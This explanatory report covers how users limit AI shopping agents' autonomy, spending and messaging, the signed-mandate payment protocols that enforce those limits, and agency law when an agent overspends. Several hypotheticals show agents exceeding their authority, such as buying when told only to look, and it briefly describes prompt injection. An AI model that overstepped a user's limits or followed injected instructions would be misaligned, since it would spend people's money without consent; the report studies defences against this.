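# User permissions for AI agents and the law: who decides what an agent may do, spend and say

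## What does it mean to give an AI agent permission, and who else sets its limits?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user, such as buying goods, booking travel or sending messages. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) contrasts agents with language models used as tools. Someone who asks a language model for a draft email still decides whether to send it. An AI agent can plan and carry out the whole task while the person checks on it occasionally or not at all.

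People who give tasks to AI agents can attach conditions. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) describes agents that work under spending caps and lists of approved services. A user grant is the permission that one user gives to one AI agent, together with the limits on that permission. It may be a sentence in a chat window, switches in a settings menu, or both.

The user writes only the grant. Companies and legislatures also limit what the agent may do. The company that supplies the agent (the agent provider) sets rules for it, as does the site or service where the agent acts (the destination platform), such as an online shop. Each of these rules is a platform policy, whether the company writes it into a contract or builds it into software. Legislatures add statutes on contracts, payments, consumer protection and, more recently, AI.

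All three sources limit the agent's autonomy (what it may do without asking first), spending (how much of the user's money it may commit) and communication (whom it may contact and what it may tell them).

### Agents that buy and write for people

Consumer agents of this kind are about two years old. OpenAI released its first, Operator, in January 2025. According to Kolt, it could order groceries and book restaurants and flights, among other things. On 8 September 2026, Meta launched a personal agent called Muse for adults in the United States. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Muse can send email and book travel for users, and quoted Meta's statement that it can also "negotiate on their behalf". Muse can also call customer service (ABC News, *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent*, 2026). It launched in the United Kingdom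 in November (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026).

OpenAI's current personal agents are called dots. *Getting started with your dot* describes an assistant with its own computer that keeps working on a project between conversations. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI gave dots a way to pay, which it described in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The wallet went first to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers with eligible US cards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

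The best count of what these agents buy comes from *Agentic BFCM* (2026) by Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud. It covers only orders that an agent handled from finding the product to paying for it. Between 26 and 30 November 2026, such orders ran at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season across the merchants in Forter's network. The average agent order this season was $218, against $98 for direct purchases, and about 28% of agent orders were $200 or more. In the week to 29 November, Muse placed 53% of agent orders, xAI's Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%.

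A multiple of a very small number can still be small, though, and other figures suggest that this one is. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, cites an analysis by the consulting firm Bain that found AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Wahba also reports a survey in which 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. The larger numbers in holiday reports mostly don't measure buying by agents. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites grew 91% in a year, but that figure counts shoppers who clicked a link in an AI service and then, presumably in most cases, did their own buying.

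The agents also make mistakes. In the autumn Visa sent 22 of them shopping for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each. By Wahba's account, only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. The others often failed because the agent misinterpreted what the shopper wanted or didn't ask the right questions. These mistakes give users a good reason to set a spending limit.

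Not all shops have agreed to this. Forter found that in the week of 23 November, 80% of agent orders went through shops' ordinary web pages, where the agent clicks and fills in forms as a person would, up from 15% in early September. The other 20% went through a commerce protocol, a technical interface through which the shop hands its checkout to the agent. Retailers are setting different limits in response, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), Amazon moved to block Muse almost immediately, and United Airlines announced restrictions in November that also cover agents coming in through travel agencies and aggregators.

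### One coat and three sets of rules

Suppose a user tells her agent to buy a winter coat, to spend up to $200 without asking her, to message sellers, and to keep her home address private until it has placed an order. The agent orders a coat for $260 without asking her first.

Her instructions on autonomy, spending and communication are clearer than most, but they leave gaps. She has not told the agent whether the $200 includes tax and delivery, whether "message sellers" covers haggling, or whether a postcode, which a shop may need for a delivery quote, counts as part of her home address. Kolt raises the same problem with a much looser instruction, to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. It leaves unclear whether the user has authorised every platform and every method, when the agent should come back for consent, and whether it may pass some of the work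 to another agent.

The table pairs her instructions with rules that companies and legislatures have already made.

| Source of the limit | Autonomy | Spending | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| User grant | The user of a dot chooses what it can do on its own and can pause it at any time, as OpenAI explains | The coat buyer lets her agent spend up to $200 without asking | The coat buyer withholds her home address until the agent has placed an order |
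| Platform policy | Amazon blocks outside shopping agents from its site, as PYMNTS reports | Meta requires a separate approval for each purchase by Muse, as GeekRadar reports | OpenAI keeps the user's card details from the agent, which therefore cannot pass them to a seller |
| Statute (European Union) | An online buyer must have the chance to review, correct and confirm an order, as Rida explains | A payment requires strong customer authentication, a strict identity check on the payer, as Rida explains | The AI Act requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, as Rida explains |

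The statutory rules discussed here are all European. An American buyer's legal position depends largely on statutes about electronic contracts and card payments that predate agents of this kind.

The spending column shows that neither product, as its maker described it in November 2026, would let the coat buyer give the permission she has in mind. Meta requires a new approval at every checkout, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card. OpenAI requires a security check, such as a face or fingerprint scan, for every purchase through its wallet. A user of either product would see the $260 total and could decline. In a statement that Steele quotes, OpenAI says it expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance within spending limits, product categories or time periods. The coat buyer has an agent of that later kind, or one from a provider with looser rules.

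### The legal words

Lawyers used the word "agent" long before software companies did, and in a narrower sense. The standard American definition is in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. As Kolt quotes it, agency arises when one person (the principal) agrees that another (the legal agent) shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the legal agent consents. A purchasing manager who signs a supply contract is a legal agent, and the employer, as principal, then has to pay for the supplies.

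On the prevailing view, the coat buyer's software does not fit this definition. A comment in the Restatement classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which puts them closer to a telephone than to a purchasing manager. Kolt calls this the apparent consensus but notes that the comment is qualified by the words "at present". He adds that a number of scholars reject it because, in their view, agency law already copes with helpers who use discretion and sometimes depart from their instructions. In Europe, Rida writes, an AI agent has no legal personality and is a technical means of expressing someone's will. But Rida also applies the law of representation to what the software does, so the user's limits still count. The comparison a court prefers matters a good deal, because someone who misdials a telephone has still made the call, whereas an employer can sometimes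 disown a purchase by a manager who ignored a spending limit.

A third party is anyone outside the grant who deals with the agent or is affected by its actions. In the coat buyer's case, the third parties are the shop that took the order and every seller who received a message. Third parties usually cannot see the grant, so the law of agency recognises both actual and apparent authority. Actual authority rests on what the legal agent reasonably understands the principal to want. Apparent authority rests on what a third party reasonably believes because of the principal's own words or conduct.

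A default rule is a legal rule that applies unless the parties agree otherwise. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law behind most American state law on sales of goods, the place of delivery is the seller's place of business unless the contract says otherwise. A shop can agree instead to deliver to the buyer's door. A mandatory rule applies whatever the parties agree. A consumer in the European Union who buys a coat online generally has 14 days to change her mind, and a clause in the shop's terms that took this right away would have no effect. A user's grant of permission to an agent can therefore have a large effect where the law supplies only default rules, but it cannot override a mandatory rule.

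### What the $260 order leaves open

Does the order bind her? She allowed the agent to spend up to $200 without asking her, but the shop received an ordinary order with a working means of payment, and the order may not have mentioned her limit.

At least four parties could bear the loss: the buyer, the shop, the bank that issued her card, and the agent provider whose software overspent. The size of the loss is also unclear. It could be the whole $260, the $60 above her limit, or very little if she can return the coat.

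The shop's terms may also exclude AI agents, as Amazon's blocking of Muse suggests some shops would like. The buyer could have used the same web pages herself, and she has authorised the agent to use them for her. Whether her permission is enough if the shop refuses to allow agents is a separate question from whether she owes the shop money.

She told the agent to write to sellers without revealing her address. She didn't say whether it could reveal her $200 limit, and a seller who knows that limit has little reason to offer a $150 coat for $150. She also didn't say whether the agent should tell sellers that it is software.

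### Three ways a private permission can scale to law

The coat buyer's limit is so far a private matter between her and her agent provider. A permission like hers could "scale to law" in three different senses.

A user's $200 limit on her agent protects her against a shop that never agreed to it only if some legal rule gives the limit effect against the shop. Rida describes one way to do this under eIDAS 2, the European Union's revised framework for digital identity. A person's official digital wallet can carry an attestation, a standard electronic statement such as "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y", which a merchant can check online before accepting the order. Rida adds that under most European civil codes, an act beyond that authority generally does not bind the person represented, with an exception for apparent authority. When Rida was writing, in December 2025, the rules needed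 to put this into practice were still being introduced in stages.

Scaling can also mean putting many people's differently worded permissions into common terms. One user types "up to $200", another types "nothing too pricey", and a third wants to hear about anything more expensive than last year's coat. No shop or bank can interpret millions of such sentences, so somebody has to turn them into fields that a machine can check. Rida's attestations have fields for caps, duration and authorised actions, and OpenAI's planned settings are much the same. The $200 limit fits easily into such a field, but the user or the software has to pick a number for "nothing too pricey". Whoever designs the fields has a large say in what users can ask for.

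Lastly, a permission may be subject to limits that no individual can lift. Suppose the coat buyer lives in France and tells her agent to pose as a human when it writes to sellers. Her consent would not remove the AI Act's disclosure requirement, because it protects the sellers. The bank's duty to authenticate a payment protects her and others, but she cannot waive it simply by telling her agent to skip the check.

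These developments may not happen together. A few payment companies could put most users on common terms without a new statute, and a shop could still consider itself not bound by the resulting limits. A legislature could also require disclosure from every agent but leave the courts to decide what legal effect a $200 cap has.

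## How is a user's permission recorded, checked and withdrawn?

The coat buyer's $200 limit has no effect unless software checks the order against it before the money moves. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives a hypothetical case without such a check. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. When she disputes the charge, the retailer has a record of an order made through her account, the agent provider has her instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task she set.

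### Why the shop accepted the order

Many websites use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one service access to an account at another without handing over a password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online calendar that reads someone's itinerary from an airline. The user logs in to the airline and approves the connection. The calendar then receives an access token, a piece of data that it presents with each request. The token has one or more scopes, which are the kinds of access the user approved, such as reading bookings but not changing them. The airline checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the request.

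OAuth is designed to let access continue after the user has gone offline. This works well for a calendar, but it can also let an agent make a purchase the user no longer permits. Suppose a user connected her agent to a shop three weeks ago and approved a scope that covers checkout. Today she tells the agent, in the agent provider's chat, only to look. Her message doesn't change the token. If the agent tries to buy a shirt anyway, the shop can complete the sale without breaking OAuth's rules, because the token is valid and has the right scope.

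A search-only token would have stopped the order. But a user who wants the agent to find a shirt today and buy a coat tomorrow would have to change the connection each time, and an ordinary scope such as "checkout" doesn't specify a price. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes a general mismatch between tokens, whose contents are fixed once the user approves them, and agents, which can come up with actions that nobody listed in advance.

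### From a sentence to a rule

The alternative is to turn today's instruction into a form that the shop's software can check. South and colleagues describe how this could work for files. A user writes that an agent may read and edit the directories about "projectAlpha" but must stay out of the financial folders. A language model turns the sentence into an access policy that lists the projectAlpha directories and denies access to one called "financials2023". The user reads the policy, corrects it if necessary and approves it. Ordinary software then enforces it without a language model.

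They do this because they don't trust plain language as the only safeguard. A phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts, and an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that lead the model to ignore the user's (a prompt injection). Neither problem affects a file system that blocks access to a folder. So they recommend strict limits on which resources an agent can use, such as files, accounts and sites, and they treat limits on tasks mainly as guidance.

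Limiting the resources an agent can reach works better for folders than for shopping. In the shirt example, the agent needs the same site, and perhaps the same account, whether it is browsing or buying. The limit helps the user only if someone can separate the two, for instance by withholding her card or blocking the checkout page.

Luitel's structured version of the shirt task does limit the action. The agent may search for 15 minutes, but it may not buy anything or pass purchasing power to another agent. The user approves this version before the agent starts, and the provider keeps her original words so that investigators can compare the two if something goes wrong. Her request doesn't mention 15 minutes, so the software must have added that limit. The addition is harmless, but a model could just as easily turn "around $200" into $220. South and colleagues concede that users may miss subtle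 translation errors, especially in long policies.

After she approves the rule, the agent provider digitally signs a record that links her account, the specific agent and the task. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check, and the check fails if anyone has altered the record. The agent presents the record to the shop, and at checkout the shop compares the proposed purchase with the rule. The "no purchase" rule now stops the sale, which the old OAuth token would have allowed.

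The shop, the payment service and the provider each log what happened under the same task reference. This random label links their entries but gives the agent no authority. The user gets a plain-language receipt, which in Luitel's example ends: "The purchase was blocked because buying was not authorized."

### A credential for the user, the agent and the task

South and colleagues worked out the signed record in more detail, building on OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth that lets people log in to one site with an account from another, such as Google. The user logs in to the OpenID Provider, the company that confirms her identity, registers her agent there and then issues a delegation token. The full credential has three parts.

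| Token | What it contains | What it proves to a shop |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | Information about the user, as in an everyday login | Which person the agent acts for |
| Agent ID token | An identifier for the agent and, optionally, its capabilities and known limitations | That the visitor is an AI agent, and which one |
| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, the limits on the task, an expiry time or a way to check for withdrawal, and the user's signature | That this user gave this agent this permission |

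The delegation token, which is the new part, refers to one user and one agent, so another agent that obtained it could not properly use it. Any service that trusts the OpenID Provider can check all three tokens.

The permission record lists the agent's limitations so that services can account for them. South and colleagues imagine a physician's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with the physician's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a patient's complete file, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can read only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat that the physician overlooks. If the portal had received a record that the agent couldn't process video, it could have asked for a human review.

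The paper describes the design's drawbacks. The OpenID Provider can track an agent from site to site and build a profile of its user. Signed credentials that the user's device shows directly to the shop would reveal less, but less software supports them. In some settings, the limit also holds only if the other party enforces it, so a shop could read "no purchase" and still sell the shirt.

### Two mandates for one purchase

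Payment companies have since built something similar for shopping. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and *Agentic Payment Protocol* specifies the current version, 0.2. The protocol's central element is the mandate, a signed record of what the user allowed the agent to buy and on what conditions.

Each purchase has two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the shop. The Payment Mandate covers the amount and the means of payment, and goes to the company that supplies the payment credential, the shop's payment processor and, if there is one, the card network. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how the system fits into a wider shopping protocol, describes the Checkout Mandate as protecting the business and the Payment Mandate as protecting the funds.

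AP2's *Flow Examples* describes the simpler case, in which the user is present at checkout. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs the checkout document. The agent drafts the two mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model. The user sees the items and the total there and approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates. The credential supplier checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token for the purchase. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate against the cart, and the payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that checkout.

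A hash, a short code computed from the checkout document, ties these together. If the agent exchanged a $190 coat for a $260 one after the user had approved, the hash would no longer match and the shop would have to refuse the order. The specification requires all this because it treats the agent itself as a potential attacker. Every check has to run in conventional code, even at a shop that uses an AI agent to talk to customers.

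### Buying while the user is away

The coat buyer wants her agent to buy without checking back with her, so she needs to sign an "open mandate", AP2's term for a set of conditions instead of a finished cart. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives two examples: buy these shoes when the price drops below $100, and buy two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The agent must first state its understanding of what to buy, and the user must confirm it and authenticate herself.

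The open mandate names a cryptographic key that belongs to her agent, so no other agent can use the mandate. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase and presents the two together. The shop and the payment companies then compare the purchase with the conditions she signed. In the coat case, the $200 ceiling would be in the open Payment Mandate, and the credential supplier would have to reject a payment of $260. Unless the shop processes its own payments, it need not see the ceiling, which helps a buyer whose agent is haggling.

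A condition like "near the main stage" is harder to check than a limit of $1,000. AP2's *Agent Authorization* says a company must treat any condition its software doesn't recognise as failed. The shop can then send the purchase back to the user for direct approval. This will annoy some users, but without the rule an agent could ignore any condition that a shop can't interpret.

An open mandate also creates a risk of repeat purchases, since an agent could use a $200 mandate to buy a $190 coat at each of three shops. AP2 forbids the agent to present the mandate again unless it has received a signed rejection of the previous attempt. This rule depends on the agent's compliance, but the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a careful payment company would keep its own list of used mandates.

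Mastercard's version has a similar structure. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, announced it in March as a joint development with Google that would work with AP2. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification numbered 0.1 when Mastercard updated it in April, describes three layers of signed credentials with very different lifetimes:

- The company that supplies the payment credential identifies the user and her device in a credential that lasts about a year.
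- The user signs her conditions, which last between 24 hours and 30 days if she won't be present for the purchase. If she is present, she signs the final purchase instead, and that approval lasts about 15 minutes.
- The agent signs the specific purchase it has chosen in her absence. This layer lasts about five minutes and has one part for the payment network and another for the shop.

The draft also specifies which conditions a machine can enforce. In its example, a request for a tennis racket and balls under $300 from a named shop, software can check the amount and the shop, but product name, brand, colour and size serve only as "informational context". Software would therefore enforce the coat buyer's $200 limit but might accept a coat two sizes too small. AP2's sample mandate avoids the problem by naming one exact product, a gold sneaker that appears to be a women's size 9, but someone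 who asks for "a winter coat" hasn't chosen the product yet.

Google and Mastercard have given both designs to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, as a starting point for common specifications. People from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments group. A parallel group on how agents authenticate has a vice-chair from Amazon, whose site blocks outside shopping agents.

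Meta, Walmart, Stripe and several others are drafting a standard for how personal agents deal with businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for payment cards, is working on a way for shops, banks and card networks to see what a consumer authorised. The three groups don't routinely exchange this information today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

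All of these designs need the shop or the payment company to take part. Forter found that most agent orders still go through ordinary web pages. The shop probably never asks for a mandate there, so the user depends on checks by her agent provider or whoever supplies the means of payment.

### How to divide $200 between two agents

An agent may hand part of a job to another agent. AP2's current specification doesn't cover this, so the principles come from research on access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what. The basic principle, which Ibrahim and Li call attenuation, is that authority may only shrink as it passes from one agent to the next. Without it, an agent with a $200 limit could create a helper with a $500 limit and ask the helper to do the buying.

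Suppose a user allows her agent to spend $200 on a coat and a pair of boots. The agent gives one sub-agent $120 for the coat and another $80 for the boots, leaving itself nothing to spend. Whatever the sub-agents buy, they can't spend more than $200 of her money in total.

Suppose the agent lets each of the two sub-agents spend the full $200. Neither has a higher limit than the agent that appointed it, so each handover passes a check on its own. One sub-agent then buys a coat for $170 and the other buys boots for $140. Both have stayed within their limits, but together they have spent $310 of the user's money. They could have spent up to $400, and ten sub-agents could have spent up to $2,000.

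In general, if an agent has a budget *B* and gives its sub-agents limits *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, it isn't enough that each limit is no larger than *B*. The limits must satisfy

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ + *r* ≤ *B*,

where *r* is whatever the first agent keeps for itself. This is peculiar to limits that get used up. The agent can safely copy an expiry time or a list of approved shops to every sub-agent, because ten agents that must all stop at midnight still stop at midnight.

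A fixed split can block purchases that fit the total budget. If the right coat costs $130 and the boots cost $50, the total of $180 is within the $200 budget, but the coat agent can't buy the coat with its $120 share. A shared running total would solve this, provided that the system deducts each purchase before it allows the next. If one sub-agent requests $130 and the other requests $90 at the same moment, and the system checks both requests against the full $200, they will spend $220 between them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called Bounded Agents that keeps this kind of shared budget. Its guarantee assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time.

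Limits in words are harder to pass from one agent to another than limits in dollars. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent restate the limit in structured form. In their example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and forwards the user's restrictions. The accounting agent restates these as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and either the user or the first agent approves that interpretation. Similarly, before the coat buyer's agent let a helper write to sellers, the helper would need to restate her instruction to keep her address private until the order is placed, and she or her agent would need to approve the restatement.

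### Taking permission back

A user who changes her mind needs every copy of the permission to stop working. The crudest way to do this is to make the permission expire quickly. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish the task, and the sample mandate in its documentation lasts one hour. An hour is too short for someone waiting for the price of shoes to fall below $100, which is presumably why Mastercard allows up to 30 days. If a permission lasts that long, the user needs a way to cancel it before it expires.

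South and colleagues' delegation token can include an address where a shop can check whether the user has withdrawn it, but this works only if the shop checks. Under AIP, a 2026 draft protocol at the IETF, the main standards body for the internet, an operator can revoke a compromised agent immediately, but the revocation can take up to a set time to reach its sub-agents. The draft is an individual proposal and has no status as a standard.

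It can also be unclear how much a withdrawal should switch off, for example when two people share an agent and one withdraws permission while the other still relies on the agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that treats each permission as a separate link and keeps a shared agent available as long as one independent link to it remains valid.

Some effects outlast a permission, however the system is designed. A sub-agent may keep working after the main agent has changed its plan. A copy of a document may survive after the agent has lost access to the original. If a confirmation fails to arrive, the agent may repeat an action that had already gone through, such as ordering the coat buyer a second coat. Revoking a permission doesn't cancel an order that the shop has already accepted.

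### What researchers can and can't yet enforce

Zhou and Zhang survey research from 2024 to 2026 on access control for agents. The best-developed techniques apply a precise rule to an action that the software can observe. The Progent system checks each of an agent's tool calls, including its details, and asks for approval before widening the agent's permissions. ToolFence checks whether calls stay within a budget and where their sensitive values came from. With SUDP, the agent never has the login details. A separate custodian holds them and carries out only the operation that the user approved. Cryptography can also prevent a credential from granting more access when one agent passes it to another, but it doesn't by itself add up what several sub-agents spend.

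Another system, ceLLMate, intercepts the requests that a browser sends. For shopping, this may currently be more useful than any mandate, because it could also work at shops that don't ask for one.

The trouble is that each technique depends on something that the others have to supply. Explicit rules are only as good as the translation from the user's words, and checks on tool calls miss whatever happens outside those calls. Zhou and Zhang identify several problems that remain open even when the individual parts work:

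- The user gives permission before the agent knows what it will have to do. Different ways of completing the same task can require different permissions, and a completed task doesn't show that the agent stayed within its authority.
- An agent needs information from outsiders but shouldn't take permission from them. A seller's message can tell the agent that the coat now costs $260, but it can't raise the buyer's limit.
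- A restriction has to keep its meaning as it moves between systems. Permission to read a document doesn't include permission to send it to someone, and a rule about approved recipients has to bind every tool and sub-agent that handles the document.
- A permission that was valid when the agent prepared an action may have lapsed by the time the action takes effect.

Zhou and Zhang also argue that a test should look for unauthorised actions the agent could still have taken, as well as what it did. An agent that kept to $200 in a hundred trials may have had an unlimited card throughout.

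### What governments are adding

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft concept paper on 5 February 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. According to Luitel, the paper raises the questions of how an agent can prove its authority, how to connect that authority to a person, and how to produce records that others can verify.

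Those are the right questions for the shirt case, but the project's first phase wouldn't cover it. That phase deals with agents inside organisations, where one employer controls the agents and most of the systems they use. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, and a consumer's shopping agent is an outside agent to the shop. It leaves open whether to take up public-facing or personal agents later.

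The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST has since published a summary of them and now takes comments on a rolling basis.

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. Luitel reports that the bill would generally require agents to keep real-time records of what they do if their users have given them documented, limited and revocable authority. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that authority. But it would not expressly require the chain of evidence that the shirt user needs, which runs from the user's instruction through the shop to the payment.

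The European Union's digital identity wallets could carry such evidence. McConvey (2026), in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*, reports that the FIDO Alliance and a European project called WE BUILD see the wallets as a basis for trust in AI agents. The wallets look technically suitable because AP2 can accept a mandate that the user has signed with a credential from an outside issuer, and a wallet could hold that credential. The shop then has to trust the issuer, but not every agent provider.

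The wallet would also carry some legal weight. According to Rida, nobody in the EU may reject an attestation merely because it is electronic, and attestations from qualified issuers or public sources can have the same legal effect as paper. Banks and telecoms companies will have to accept the wallet where the law requires strong online identification, but an ordinary clothes shop may not have to. If an attestation caps spending at €100, someone still has to track the total, because a shop can't tell from the attestation alone whether the agent has already spent €90 elsewhere.

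### Permitted by the system or authorised by the user

The retailer in the shirt case can prove that its system permitted the order, because it has a valid token, a scope that covers checkout and a log entry. Those records do not prove that the user authorised the purchase, which Luitel stresses is a separate question.

A signed mandate comes closer to proving the user's consent, but it matters who signed it. In one version of AP2, the user signs with her own credential. In another, the agent provider shows her the mandate on its screen and then signs with its own key, and shops trust the provider to have obtained her consent. The provider must keep that key out of the agent's reach, or the agent could sign its own permissions. Even then, the main evidence of her consent comes from a company that may have a stake in who pays for a mistake.

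A mandate the user has signed can still differ from what she asked for. Suppose the coat buyer types "up to $200", the language model drafts a mandate for $260 to leave room for tax and delivery, and she approves it without noticing. Every later check succeeds, and the mandates and receipts all show that she authorised $260. Her $200 limit appears only in the chat. AP2 doesn't specify how an agent should turn a request into a mandate, how long anyone must keep the evidence, or how the parties should use it in a dispute.

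## Is the user bound when an agent goes beyond its instructions?

Even if the coat buyer can prove that she set a $200 limit and that her agent ignored it, she may still owe the shop $260. Whether she does depends mostly on what the shop knew when it took the order and what she did once she found out.

If the agent were a person, an American court would apply the common law of agency, which the Restatement summarises. Lawyers disagree about how much of that law applies to software. The rules are easiest to understand by imagining a human assistant who has the same instructions and makes the same $260 purchase.

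### What the assistant may do

An agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it. This slightly simplifies the test in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The authority is express if the principal spelled it out, and implied if the agent reasonably takes the act to be part of the job.

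In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) describe an assistant told to send a document overnight, for up to $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. UPS charges $95 and the Postal Service $75. The assistant picks UPS because the mail has been unreliable lately. The instructions didn't mention UPS, but the choice is reasonable, so the assistant probably had implied authority to make it. An assistant who spent $150 would have gone beyond that authority and would owe the principal the extra $50.

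The coat buyer's assistant had no express authority to spend $260. It's hard to imply any either, because she had told it to ask her about a more expensive coat. A $195 coat that comes to $212 with delivery would be a closer case, since the assistant might reasonably have thought the limit applied to the price tag. But Kolt points out that an agent sometimes has a duty to seek clarification, and here a short message would have settled the matter.

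An agent can also exceed its authority while staying under a spending limit. The law firm FBT Gibbons imagines an office manager who tells an AI agent to reorder "the usual" printer toner. It's out of stock, so the agent buys a substitute from an unfamiliar seller and pays extra for overnight delivery. The agent's settings permitted the purchase, since they allowed substitutes and the price was below the limit, but the manager can still argue that the instruction to reorder "the usual" didn't authorize it.

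### What the shop may believe

The shop hasn't heard the buyer's instructions, so it would rely on apparent authority. As Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains, apparent authority, like actual authority, requires a reasonable belief that comes from the principal's own words or conduct, but the belief must be the third party's rather than the agent's.

Suppose the buyer phoned the shop to say that her assistant would order a coat on her account, but said nothing about price. A $260 order for one coat looks ordinary to the shop. The buyer has to pay for it and then recover the extra money from her assistant, because her price limit applies only between the two of them.

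If secret limits always counted, a customer could set a limit of $1, let the assistant order freely and keep only the bargains. The rule may still seem hard on someone who set a limit.

A buyer can create apparent authority without saying anything, simply by carelessly giving the agent the outward signs of authority, according to *Panamerican Operating, Inc. v. Maud Smith Estate*, a 2013 Texas appeal decision. A logged-in account with a saved card looks like such a sign. The same decision requires the third party to use reasonable diligence, so a shop that receives an order for forty coats in different sizes should probably check that the buyer authorised it.

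An assistant cannot give itself apparent authority just by saying that it may act for the user. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, illustrate apparent authority with a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she may sign contracts for the bar. Under the Restatement's test, her statement alone would not establish that authority. The distributor would have to rely on something the bar did, such as making her the manager.

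So it matters how an AI agent got access to the checkout. If the buyer connected the agent to her shop account and approved access to checkout, the shop can cite her own conduct. If the shop has only the agent provider's assurance that the agent may buy, its case is weaker. FBT Gibbons notes that merchants may see only the signals the platform chooses to send, and it's doubtful whether those count as the user's words or conduct.

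Most agent orders still go through ordinary web pages, where the shop may think the buyer herself is clicking. Apparent authority fits this case badly, because the shop doesn't believe it is dealing with an agent. The shop would do better to argue that an order from her account counts as her own.

A user who has the assistant buy in its own name can still be bound when it goes beyond her instructions. Under the Restatement, an undisclosed principal, meaning one whose existence the third party doesn't know about, can't rely on private instructions that give the agent less authority than the third party would reasonably have expected if it had known about her. The same rule could matter if an agent provider buys goods in its own name and passes them on to users.

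A user can also be bound by what her agent does after she privately withdraws its authority. Under the Restatement, ending an agent's actual authority doesn't by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorized. A user who tells her agent in a chat window to stop buying should therefore also disconnect it from the shop.

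### If the shop saw the $200 limit

The result changes if the order arrived marked "authorised up to $200". The shop could not then reasonably believe that the agent was authorised to spend $260, and the buyer would owe nothing unless she later approved the purchase. In *Ratification*, DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, describes a third party who deals with an agent it knows to be unauthorised as gambling on that approval.

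So the buyer has a reason to reveal her limit, but also a reason to hide it while her agent haggles. If she hides it from the shop under Google's payment protocol, the company that supplies the payment credential should still block the $260 payment. But if the block fails, she can't easily argue that the shop knew her limit.

The agent could avoid this by negotiating first and sending the limit with the final order. The limit would have to reach the shop in a form that counts as notice. A shop that has agreed to accept signed mandates would struggle to argue that it never read one. A limit is less likely to count as notice if it is in a data field that the shop's software has always ignored, although the Texas requirement of diligence would help the buyer.

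### After she finds out

Even without actual or apparent authority, the buyer can become liable through what she does next, or fails to do.

Estoppel applies if she intentionally or carelessly lets a third party believe that a transaction is on her account, and the third party justifiably relies on that belief to its detriment. It can also apply if she knows about the mistake and doesn't take reasonable steps to correct it. Suppose she receives an order confirmation on Monday, sees the $260 total and does nothing. On Wednesday the shop shortens the coat's sleeves to the measurements in the order. She could have prevented this with an email, so the shop has a good claim. Its claim would be weaker if it had only moved a standard coat from one shelf to another, because it would have lost almost nothing.

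A user who approves an unauthorised purchase afterwards, knowing all the material facts, ratifies it. The purchase then binds her as if the agent had acted with actual authority.

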